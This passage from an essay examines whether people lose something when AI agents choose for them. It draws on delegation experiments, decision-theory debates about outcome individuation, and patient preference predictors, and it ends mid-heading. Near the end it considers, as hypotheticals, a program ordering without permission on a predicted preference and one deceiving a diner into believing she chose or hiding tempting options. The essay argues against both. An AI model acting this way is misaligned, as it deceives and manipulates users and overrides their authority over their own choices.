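The two algorithms might differ on a choice between £10 for certain and a 50% chance of £24, which is worth £12 on average. The first takes the gamble for everyone, while the second takes the £10 for a cautious person who has always preferred safe payments.

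Most participants delegated to the first algorithm from the start, but clearly fewer delegated to the one that imitated them. Participants tended to stick with their decision over the rounds. After a lottery paid nothing, they became more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm, but not the first one. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause of the difference.

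One remaining explanation is that "pick the highest average" is a rule anyone can understand and check, while a prediction of one's own tastes is harder to verify. Cautious participants may also see their caution as a weakness and want a delegate without it. After a bad result, people can blame luck if the algorithm followed a sensible general rule, but if it tried to imitate them, they may suspect that it got their tastes wrong.

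Another possible reason follows from the manager's inequality. An algorithm that picks what a person would have picked earns them what they would have earned alone. B then equals the value of their own choices, so even a slight wish to choose is enough to make them refuse, unless the algorithm saves them noticeable effort. An algorithm that offers higher average winnings gives them something in return for the lost choice. If so, the better personalisation works, the less attractive it could make a delegate, at least for people who don't mind the effort of choosing. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

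### Asking people what they would hand over

Lotteries and price-setting games leave out most of what people might want an AI agent to do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 possible uses of AI across nine areas of life, from booking travel and finding recipes to emotional support. Each person assessed one randomly selected use from each area, which gave about 2,600 assessments, or just under 60 per use.

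People were more willing to hand over communication and travel to AI, and less willing to hand over mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the AI, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less when they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a good deal between areas but were not associated with the wish to automate once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

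The result about fulfilment fits the idea that activities such as mowing one's own lawn are a source of procedural utility. But fulfilment can come from doing a task as well as from choosing. A keen cook who lets an AI agent plan dinner loses only the choice of recipe, while one who buys a ready meal also loses the cooking. In their written answers, many participants were content for AI to do much of the work if they could stay involved, supervise it or keep the final decision. This suggests that they could separate doing from choosing, and that they often wanted to keep the choice.

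A survey like this can show which tasks people are reluctant to delegate and which attitudes go together, but not whether fear of losing fulfilment causes the reluctance. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may well say both that it would spoil an activity and that they don't want AI to do it. An experiment could give better evidence by describing the same task to some people as a chore and to others as a hobby, then comparing how often each group delegates it.

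We also can't tell from a survey what people would do. Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu found in 2023 that a stated preference for human advice did not predict whether people used the advice. Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey gave up nothing by asking for the final say, so their answers don't measure how much they valued it.

### How much applies to current AI agents?

When people can delegate a decision of their own that has real consequences, they mostly seem to mind an AI delegate no more than a human one, and often less. A general dislike of machines therefore can't explain much of the refusal to delegate in these experiments. Doubt about competence explains some of it, since people delegate more when they learn how well an algorithm performs. The wish to choose for themselves is the most likely explanation for much of the rest. However, only the experiments on hiring and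 forecasting test this directly with both human and AI delegates, and overconfidence could account for part of their results.

Many of the studies used systems that did very little by current standards. A statistical model that produces one forecast at a time can't ask what its user wants, explain itself or correct a mistake. Findings about distrust are the most likely to be out of date, because we can learn little from people's opinion of a simple model about how they judge an agent they have used every day for a year.

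Current agents also save far more effort than delegating in a laboratory, which typically saves a few seconds' thought. An agent that plans a holiday may save an evening, and someone who values choosing for themselves at a few pence would rarely give that up. But the agent also settles dozens of matters at once, such as the flight, the hotel and what to see, and the traveller may care about some of them much more than about a lottery.

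AI's advantage over human delegates may not last, because part of it seems to come from the belief that a machine has no motives of its own. An agent may lose some of that advantage if it chats like a person or if its provider earns a commission on the hotels it books. The algorithms in the experiments had no such conflicts of interest.

The wish to choose depends least on how good the delegate is, so it is the reason for not delegating that is least likely to fade as AI improves. But people may still delegate more. The manager who wanted £112 before she would let software pick her recruits will hand the job to software that earns her £150, even if she enjoys choosing as much as ever.

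## When do two outcomes count as the same outcome?

Sen describes a person who won't take the last mango but is glad to be handed it. These preferences don't look inconsistent if "the last mango, which I took" and "the last mango, which someone gave me" count as different outcomes. Philosophers call this redescribing or reindividuating the outcomes.

The individuation of outcomes is the rule for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. Without such a rule, people can excuse any choice by redescribing its outcome.

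### Why not count every difference?

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes a way to excuse any circular preference. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This breaks transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The circle disappears if we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", because the person then ranks the first of these above B, B above C, and C above the second.

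Splitting an outcome in two works equally well for people whose preferences make no sense. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. His preferences become consistent if buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen counts as a different outcome from buying Fiat when he couldn't.

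Sen raised the same objection about menus. If every change of menu makes a new option, a mango from the small basket and a mango from the large one are different options, and no option ever appears on two menus. Property alpha and the weak axiom both compare choices from menus that share options, so everyone would satisfy them, even a person who tossed a coin for each piece of fruit. We would therefore learn nothing about people by testing these conditions.

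Decision theorists had already worried about this with gambles. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that once "nothing, with regret" is separated from plain "nothing", "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Amos Tversky's 1975 remark that without constraints on how outcomes are described, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

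### Listing what everyone receives

A more modest idea is to describe an outcome by what each person ends up with. This works well for the mango and for another of Sen's examples, in which someone chooses the medium piece of cake from a small, a medium and a large one, but chooses the small piece when there is no large one. These choices violate property alpha if the options are just pieces of cake. But taking the medium piece leaves a larger one for the next person in the first case and only a smaller one in the second, so the two outcomes differ.

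In the garden party example, a list of every person and chair would be the same whether the host led the guest to the good chair or the guest grabbed it, so the list can't distinguish the two outcomes. Adding feelings to the list wouldn't help with a guest who leaves the chair purely on principle.

So the description has to mention the process, and the difficulty is knowing how much of the process to include.

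### Describing options by the person's own rule

One philosophical reply to Sen is that his examples leave out facts the chooser needs. The cake eater's rule is to take the next-to-largest piece. Following it requires comparing the pieces, so an adequate description should give each piece's rank, not just its weight. Baccelli and Mongin credit this description of the cake to Neumann (2007). The menus become {next-to-largest, largest} and {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}, and the person takes the next-to-largest piece from both. The description needs only the facts to which the person's manners apply, not any judgement about manners.

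Baccelli and Mongin object that redescriptions like this save property alpha only trivially, because once the options have new names, neither menu contains the other and no choice can violate the property. That is true when we label each piece with what it leaves for others, but it seems wrong here. The longer menu contains the shorter one, and someone who took the next-to-largest of three pieces but the largest of two would violate the property. The description therefore removes Sen's inconsistency without ruling out real ones.

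The weakness is that we have to know a person's rule before we can describe their options. Herb could claim to follow the rule "never buy Fiat when Volkswagen is available", and an adequate description of his options would then mention what else was for sale.

### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, Maurice chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

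We can make Maurice's preferences consistent by splitting "home" into "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains". Broome's rule allows this if turning down the mountains really is cowardly and that makes staying home worse. The rule doesn't allow a similar split for Herb, because the mere presence of Volkswagen shares gives him no good reason to think less of Fiat's.

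Broome used Maurice in a larger argument against a view of rationality inspired by David Hume. As *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) explains, a moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

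1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational but not transitive, so we split one of his outcomes.
3. If we may split outcomes whenever we like, transitivity rules out nothing.
4. We therefore need a limit. Either some differences don't make a new outcome, or they do but a rational person has to be indifferent between the results.
5. Both limits condemn certain preferences on their own, whatever else the person prefers.
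6. A moderate Humean can't accept that, and so must either let people have any pattern of practical preferences or stop being a Humean.

The obvious objection to step 5 is that Broome's rule makes decision theory depend on judgements about which preferences are reasonable, when the theory was supposed to check whether preferences fit together. Filipović shows how hard those judgements can be. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but knows he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly having just refused to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split the outcome, we first have to decide whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind, which is what we hoped to learn from the rule.

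Another difficulty, which Baccelli and Mongin take from the philosopher James Dreier, is that there may be a good reason for a choice that isn't the person's reason for making it. Someone who takes the small piece of cake by mistake hasn't been polite, even though politeness would justify the same choice.

This makes Broome's rule a poor tool for predicting choices, but it doesn't refute it as a rule for judging them, which is how I read it.

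### What the person actually distinguishes

Other philosophers make the answer depend on the person's own preferences or desires. Lara Buchak, whose classification Baccelli and Mongin use, draws one such rule from Dreier and another from Philip Pettit. The rule from Dreier counts two outcomes as different if the person actually prefers one to the other. The rule from Pettit counts them as different if they differ in properties that the person wants or wants to avoid.

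Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares that home was the alternative to the mountains. If Maurice simply hadn't noticed that his preferences are circular, they are irrational. If he does care, he must pass a further test. He ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above the mountains, so he should rank home without cowardice above the mountains. He can never actually face that choice, because turning down the mountains is what makes staying at home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would still pick the mountains, his preferences remain circular.

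Under this test, transitivity rules out some patterns of preference, but not many. Filipović points out that Herb can pass the test by having the right imaginary preferences, without his attitude to Fiat becoming any more sensible.

Mamou thinks the problem lies outside decision theory, because the theory assumes from the start that the description of an outcome contains everything that matters to the person. This assumption stops people from adding a detail afterwards to justify a bad choice. But Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have a Volkswagen already matters to him before he chooses, so it would go into the description.

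Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply in some areas of life and not in others. We could then hold Herb to transitivity when he invests and excuse Maurice from it when he plans a holiday. But somebody would have to decide where each requirement applies, which takes much the same kind of judgement as Broome's rule.

### When a coin decides

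The reason for counting the process as part of the outcome is especially strong when people allocate something they can't divide. The economist Peter Diamond gave such an example in 1967, in a comment on John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. In Mark Machina's version, from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

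Let v be the value she puts on either child having the treat. Expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average of its possible results, gives the toss a value of

½v + ½v = v.

That is no better than giving the treat to Abigail outright, so the mother's preference for tossing breaks the theory. But suppose a treat that a child wins in a fair toss is worth v + f, where f is the value of the fairness. The toss is then worth

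½(v + f) + ½(v + f) = v + f,

and she is right to prefer it.

Now suppose Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If the outcome is only who has the treat, he has a point, and he can make it again after every toss he loses. His mother replies that he has had his chance. Her answer makes sense if the outcome also includes the fact that Abigail won the treat fairly, because a second toss would then add nothing.

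Machina instead argued that people can reasonably depart from expected utility theory if their later preferences take account of the risks they have already run. Either way, the history of the treat has to be included in the outcome or reflected in the preferences.

Broome's rule can count the two outcomes as different, because fairness is a good reason to prefer one of them. Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. The children have equal claims to a single treat, so the mother can't do that fully. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, she could satisfy the claims equally only by giving the treat to nobody. A toss at least gives each child an equal chance.

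### Which features move the person?

Franz Dietrich and Christian List take a more systematic approach in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016). They describe each option, in its context, by the features that motivate the person choosing, and assume that this person has a single ranking of bundles of features. Two options with the same motivating features count as equally good, however else they differ.

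For person i, two features are enough: M, "it is a mango", and L, "I am taking the last of its kind".

| What i gets | Motivating features |
|---|---|
| The only mango, which i takes | M and L |
| One of two mangoes, which i takes | M |
| The only mango, which j hands over | M |
| One of two apples, whoever chooses | Neither |

The ranking "M alone, then neither, then M and L together" accounts for all three of i's preferences. It also implies that i should be just as happy to get the mango from j as to take one of two mangoes, which could turn out to be false. If i likes j's mango better, perhaps because it feels like a present, the list of features is incomplete.

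Dietrich and List allow context to matter in two ways. A feature can concern the relation between an option and its context, as L does. The context can also change which features motivate the person, as when a formal dinner makes someone think about manners. The second way needs care, because an economist who may pick a new list of features for each occasion can again explain any choice, as in Herb's case.

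### One meal and three orderers

Suppose a diner eats the same mushroom risotto on three evenings. She orders it herself on the first, a friend orders it for her on the second, and a program orders it on the third. She likes ordering for herself. When the friend orders, she enjoys his attention but dislikes feeling in his debt, and the two cancel out. She has no feelings about the program ordering for her. She therefore ranks the first evening highest and the other two equally.

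| Rule for telling outcomes apart | Outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dish alone | One | It is the same risotto |
| What everyone receives | One | Everyone at the table eats the same food each time |
| Broome's rule, if only the food gives a good reason for preference | One | Nobody could reasonably care who ordered |
| Broome's rule, if ordering for oneself does too | Two | Her own order differs from the others |
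| Broome's rule, if a friend's attention does as well | Three | All three differ in ways worth caring about |
| Her actual preferences | Two | She is indifferent between the friend and the program |
| Properties she wants or wants to avoid | Three | Only the friend's order brings attention and debt |
| Dietrich and List's motivating features | Three | Each order has a different bundle |
| Every difference in the process | At least three | The waiter and the rest of the menu count too |

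Broome's rule appears three times because the number of outcomes it gives depends on what we decide is worth caring about. The rule is based on which preferences would be reasonable, so her own indifference doesn't settle the matter.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the rule about properties differs from the rule about preferences, but the two rules give different answers for this diner. If her friend had a voucher, so that she owed him nothing, she would start to prefer his ordering to the program's. An economist who had treated his ordering and the program's as the same outcome would not have predicted this change.

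### What evidence could settle the number?

A diner's choices from a menu can't settle whether two outcomes are the same, because an observer may not know what she thinks she is choosing. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates and picks A. An observer concludes that this person prefers A to B, but the person took the top file without reading either. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should also record whatever they can observe beyond the menu and the choice, such as the order in which the options appeared. An observer can usually record who ordered the meal just as easily.

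Experimenters can then hold the dish fixed and measure how much the diner would pay to order it herself, much as the experiments on control premiums did with lotteries. If she would pay even though she expects the same risotto either way, she distinguishes at least two outcomes. If she would pay nothing to swap the friend with the program, the result is less informative, because she could be indifferent or have feelings that cancel out. To tell which, the experimenter has to change one feature at a time, for example by giving the friend that voucher.

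Another discipline is to allow many outcomes but restrict how their values can vary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin, says he would try to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. For the diner, a simple constraint would be

U(dish, orderer) = u(dish) + w(orderer),

where u is the value of the food and w the value of having that particular person or program order it. This treats the three risottos as three outcomes and still makes a firm prediction. If ordering the risotto herself is worth £2 more to her than having the friend order it, then ordering the steak herself must also be worth £2 more. The same formula can't describe Sen's garden party, because it never lets the ranking of chairs change with the chooser. To cover the guest, we would need an extra term for taking the best of something, and we could test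 that term on cakes and parking spaces.

A redescription also has to apply everywhere its reason applies. Baccelli and Mongin show what can go wrong with a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. It involves two choices, which we can picture as draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
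| First choice, risky option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option first and the riskier option second. This violates expected utility theory, because the two choices differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same. Defenders of the theory reply that getting nothing on ball 11 brings regret in the first choice but not in the second.

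But regret, in the usual theories, compares a prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. In both choices, that comparison is 0 against 100 on ball 11 and 100 against 500 on balls 1 to 10, and there is nothing to regret on the rest. The regrets are identical, so they can't explain why anyone would switch. Disappointment, which compares a prize with what other balls would have paid, can explain the switch, but a theory built on it violates the principle that the redescription was supposed to protect.

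The same check applies to the diner. If she says she minds the program ordering her risotto because a program can't know her tastes, she should also mind when a stranger orders for her, and mind less when the program has years of her past orders. If neither is true, she minds for some other reason.

Someone predicting the diner's behaviour needs to know how many outcomes she distinguishes, and evidence of this kind can show that. But it can't show whether she has good reason to distinguish them, so someone deciding whether she has a fair complaint about the friend who ordered for her still has to make the judgement that Broome's rule requires.

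## If an AI picks exactly what the person would have picked, is it the same outcome?

Suppose a program has years of a diner's past orders and can tell what she would pick from any menu. One evening it orders the mushroom risotto, which is exactly what she would have ordered. It is tempting to think that she has lost nothing. We can call the reasoning behind this the substitution argument:

1. The AI selects the item that the person would have selected.
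2. Everything the person values in the outcome lies in the item.
3. So the outcome is worth as much to the person as if they had selected it.
4. So the person loses nothing by letting the AI select.

Better AI can make premise 1 true more often, but it can't make premise 2 true.

### Is there a fact about what she would have picked?

Sometimes there clearly is. A diner who ordered the risotto on each of her last thirty visits would almost certainly order it again.

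It is less clear when she likes two dishes about equally. Her choice may then depend on which one the waiter mentions first, so an AI that orders before she arrives would have to predict the waiter as well. The most it could know is something like "55% risotto, 45% fish". (A wrong guess would cost her little here, at least as far as the food goes.)

The question is hardest when people have no preference until they think about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences through interaction, and that an AI system can take part in this. Someone deciding whether to move abroad may talk to friends, picture life there and change her mind twice, so her choice may depend on which friends she talks to. An AI could simulate one of those conversations, but in choosing which one, it would already be making part of her decision.

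A prediction can also become false because the person hears it. A diner who is told by a program that she will order the risotto may order the fish just to prove the program wrong.

People don't always give the same answer twice, either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that built AI agents from long interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would get 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, right.

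Premise 1 is therefore believable for settled tastes and doubtful for choices people haven't thought through, including many of the ones they care about most. But predictors are improving, so it is worth asking what would follow if the premise were true.

### Does all the value lie in the item?

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen imagined a dictator who makes every decision about work, production and consumption, and whose decisions exactly match what people would have done in a free market. Each person has the same job, earns the same income and buys the same goods as they would have in that market. Sen thought that people could still have very good reason to prefer choosing freely to obeying orders. The two economies have the same culmination outcomes (what people end up with) but different comprehensive outcomes (which also include how it came about).

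The example counts against premise 2, but a dictator raises problems that an ordering program need not. People have to obey him, and he may later be less willing to give them what they want. Part of what they would dislike is this subjection and risk, and someone who can switch off an assistant whenever she likes faces much less of either.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experience we wanted while we floated in a tank. He thought most of us wouldn't, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we had done them. He then imagined something closer to the perfect predictor, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result we would have produced, without being given orders. He was most disturbed by such machines' "living of our lives for us".

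Nozick suggested only tentatively that we want to live our lives ourselves, and his main evidence was the reader's reluctance to use the machines. That reluctance could have other causes, such as doubt that the machines would work. In a later book, *The Examined Life* (1989), he said more definitely that our choosing is one of the things we want to be real, and that the mere appearance of choosing is not enough. But he also accepted that a limited time on the experience machine might be fine. Likewise, someone who would refuse a machine that produced every result in her life could happily use one that ordered dinner. She might, though, hand over one small choice after another and lose something large, even though no single choice was worth keeping.

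### Which reasons for choosing survive?

In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) gave a more detailed account of why people want results to depend on their choices. He distinguished three kinds of value but did not claim the list was complete.

Choosing has predictive value because a person's choice is often a good guide to what they will enjoy. This is the instrumental value that economists measure, and it depends on the chooser's condition and on the alternatives to letting them choose. Scanlon's choice from a menu is a poor guide if he is drunk or eager to show off his French, and in an exotic restaurant his sophisticated friends might order better for him.

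A perfect predictor preserves this value exactly, and it also reproduces the person's mistakes. If the diner would have ordered a dish too spicy for her in order to impress her friends, the program orders it too. A program that chose what she would enjoy might serve her better, but it would no longer pick what she would have picked, so premise 1 would be false.

Demonstrative value comes from what a choice shows about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more certain to like one she chose herself, because the present means more if it reflects his feelings and his thoughts about the occasion. Suppose an AI that knows him well picks the gift he would have chosen. The gift keeps some of its demonstrative value because it still reflects his taste, since the AI would have picked something else for a different husband.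 But it loses the value of showing that he spent time thinking about her, because the AI chose it for him.

People sometimes don't want a choice to reveal anything about them. Scanlon might not want to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because others could read the result as his verdict on the two. A perfect predictor wouldn't help, because its pick would reveal what he would have decided, so he needs a delegate that ignores his preferences.

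Choosing has symbolic value where people normally decide for themselves, because being denied a choice then suggests incompetence. Scanlon might order his own meal, even though his friends are experts, to avoid showing how little he knows about food. Whether a predictor preserves this value depends on local custom and on who switched it on. If everybody lets an AI order, nobody looks incompetent. If a care home uses one only for residents it considers confused, using it is insulting even when it picks exactly the meals they would have chosen.

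Premise 2 is therefore false for the anniversary present but may well be true for washing powder. Broome's rule counts outcomes as different only if there is good reason to prefer one to the other, so it would probably distinguish the husband's two presents but not the two boxes of powder. Some people also seem to care about authorship for its own sake, like those who paid to reject a solution identical to their own.

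### How much of the result still depends on her?

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how far you still live by your own strength when something much more capable is helping you. Suppose an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you the remaining $250. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money, but if you had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million.

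Compare an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and leaves you to earn more. If you earn e dollars, where e is no more than a million, you end up with

- e + (1,000,000 − e) = 1,000,000 from the AI that tops up your earnings, and
- 1,000,000 + e from the AI that makes a fixed gift.

If you earn an extra dollar, you end up a dollar richer with the gift but no richer with the top-up. So the AI that gives more also leaves you more control over how much money you have.

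Yudkowsky concluded that people can reasonably want not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent, even if this makes them care about how the agent reached its decision. A reader suggested the simpler approach of looking at what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. That seems better, because it is easier to test an AI's behaviour than to inspect its reasoning.

The ordering program does fairly well by this test, since it would have ordered fish if the diner had been in the mood for fish. Neri and Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom shows no loss, because her taste determines the dish whether she or the program orders. But nothing she does that evening affects the result, since the program has already ordered. So either the measure leaves out part of freedom, or she has lost something else, such as taking part in the decision.

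Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered for every result. If he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure. He cared about steering his own life, and suggested that a powerful AI might help people most by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own ends. In the restaurant, that would mean a clearer menu. (One commenter doubted that such rules could stay simple, since what people want from them is complicated.)

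### Can she hand over the choice and stay in control?

One reply to these objections is that delegating is itself a choice. A diner who asks the program to order has chosen who decides, unlike anyone living under Sen's dictator. This is a good answer to the objection that she has no control, but delegating once doesn't give her everything that making each choice herself would have. For example, a husband who decides once to let an AI buy all the presents he gives hasn't thought about any of them. The reply also doesn't help if the AI merely predicts that she would have delegated and goes ahead, because that applies the substitution argument to the decision to delegate.

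Another reply comes from Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing. The opposite is feeling controlled or pressured, so a person can rely on others and still be autonomous. In a 2003 study of students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, Valery Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues found that endorsing one's cultural practices was associated with greater well-being, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. On this view, a diner who is glad to have the program order for her keeps her autonomy.

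In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) define autonomy as deciding and acting on one's own values. They accept that depending on technology for one task can make a person more autonomous overall, as when a programmer uses an AI to write code and gets more done. They worry more about losing control over decisions and values than about losing a skill such as mental arithmetic.

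Delegating a choice isn't necessarily a surrender if the person endorses it, but that endorsement doesn't make premise 2 true. People endorse many trades in which they give something up. The diner, for example, may be glad to save the effort and still miss choosing.

For other people, premise 2 is wrong in the opposite direction. Some of Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay not to choose, and the same risotto is worth more to someone who dreads choosing from a menu when the program orders it.

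Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because even someone who doesn't care who orders could lose something over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers and about how to work unaided as they relied more on decision-support systems. A diner who never orders may also not notice that her tastes have changed. The program then has only her old orders to learn from, so risotto would still look like the right choice.

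### Four ways to get the same risotto

The same dish can reach the diner's table in at least four ways.

| How the program comes to order it | What she decides | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| She tells it to order the risotto | The dish | Almost nothing |
| It proposes the risotto and she approves | Whether to accept | The dishes she never considered |
| It predicts her choice and orders without asking | Nothing that evening | The choice, and the chance to surprise herself |
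| It orders while she believes that she chose | Nothing, though she thinks otherwise | The choice, a true belief about it, and the chance to object |

#### Following an instruction

When a diner tells an AI program which dish to order, the program only passes on her choice, as a waiter would. If she gives a vaguer instruction, such as "order me something nice", she permits the program to order but leaves the choice of dish to it.

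#### Proposing and getting approval

Approval can mean a great deal or almost nothing. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on a software licence without reading it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people work with AI assistants, makes the same point about delegated work, that keeping the final choice does not by itself give a person control over what the assistant does. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that human approval can become a rubber stamp when people lack the time, information, incentives or attention to contest what the system proposes. The paper counts it as delegation whenever someone bases an important decision on an AI's recommendation with little checking, comparison or thought.

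If the program predicts a diner's choices perfectly, we can't tell from her refusals whether she considers each proposal or accepts it automatically, because she would accept every dish either way. The program would have to slip in a dish she dislikes now and then to test whether she notices.

#### Acting unasked on a prediction

If you take your neighbour's ladder without asking, you don't have permission, even if you are certain they would have lent it to you. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues similarly that an AI system needs more than an inferred preference to have a mandate to act. Accurately predicting what the diner wants doesn't give the program the authority to order it.

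There may be some decisions an assistant should hand back even when the user asks it to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether models do this when users ask them to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and intend to act on the answer. In early trials the models always left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding arguments for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The researchers think models should hand these decisions back partly because people shouldn't rely on current models for them in a brief exchange, a reason that gets weaker as models improve. They also think people should be the ultimate source of their own actions, which applies even to a model that could perfectly predict the user's choice.

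#### Acting while she believes that she chose

In the blind-choice experiment, people came to like holidays slightly more when they wrongly believed they had picked them. So the diner might enjoy the risotto more if the program let her think she had ordered it. If only her experience counts, misleading her this way may be the best way for a program to choose for her.

Nozick and Yudkowsky would both reject this arrangement, because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. It also fails the test of endorsement, since she can't endorse or refuse something she doesn't know about. A milder version would be easy to build. The program could hide every dish that might tempt her away from the risotto and let her order from what remains.

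### When the person can no longer choose

A version of the substitution argument has practical consequences in hospitals. When patients can't decide for themselves and have left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, such as a close relative. In many countries the surrogate must decide as the patient would have, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision is the right one.

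Surrogates often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. To measure this, researchers ask people which treatments they would choose in imagined situations, then ask their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that surrogates get about a third of cases wrong. A coin toss would get half wrong if the question were only whether the patient would want a treatment.

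#### From population surveys to personal models

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, gender and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want.

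Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, at least as high as typical estimates for human surrogates. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, correctly predicted about 70% of patients' choices from a sample of their earlier answers.

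Some critics objected that decisions about an individual shouldn't be based on population data, even if the predictions are accurate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records or questionnaire answers. The paper describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A model trained on her own writing might predict that she would have wanted tube feeding, even if a population model predicted that most women like her would refuse it.

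#### Is an accurate prediction enough?

Another objection is that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a daughter correctly reports that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors don't ignore her just because she never understood his reasons.

The philosopher Jakob Mainz objected that patients may care how others work out their preferences as well as which treatment they get. Someone might, for example, hate the idea of a model reading her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decide in advance whether to allow a predictor and what data it may use. That is a good answer for people who decide in time, but most people never complete an advance directive, and many of them might never make this decision either.

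*It is not about autonomy* (Annoni, 2024) argues that giving patients the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Annoni would justify predictors by other benefits, such as honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Funer and Hempeler (2026), likewise holds that even very accurate predictions reconstruct "probabilities, not authorship".

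This seems right, but when a relative guesses, the patient isn't the author of the choice either. Unlike the diner, who could have ordered for herself, the patient had lost the ability to choose before anyone used a predictor. If the predictor is more accurate than the relative, using it takes little away from her, unless she would have wanted her family to decide. The point about authorship is much stronger as a reason to ask people while they can still answer, which Funer and Hempeler recommend.

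In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised models are the wrong tool even then. If a patient's messages reveal her wishes, relatives and doctors should see the messages themselves, with their dates and context. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like her. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that quotes the relevant passages word for word. A model might still find a pattern in a thousand small remarks that relatives couldn't weigh one by one. But it could also give them false confidence, whereas a search that finds nothing would show them that evidence is lacking.

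#### Her choice or her values?

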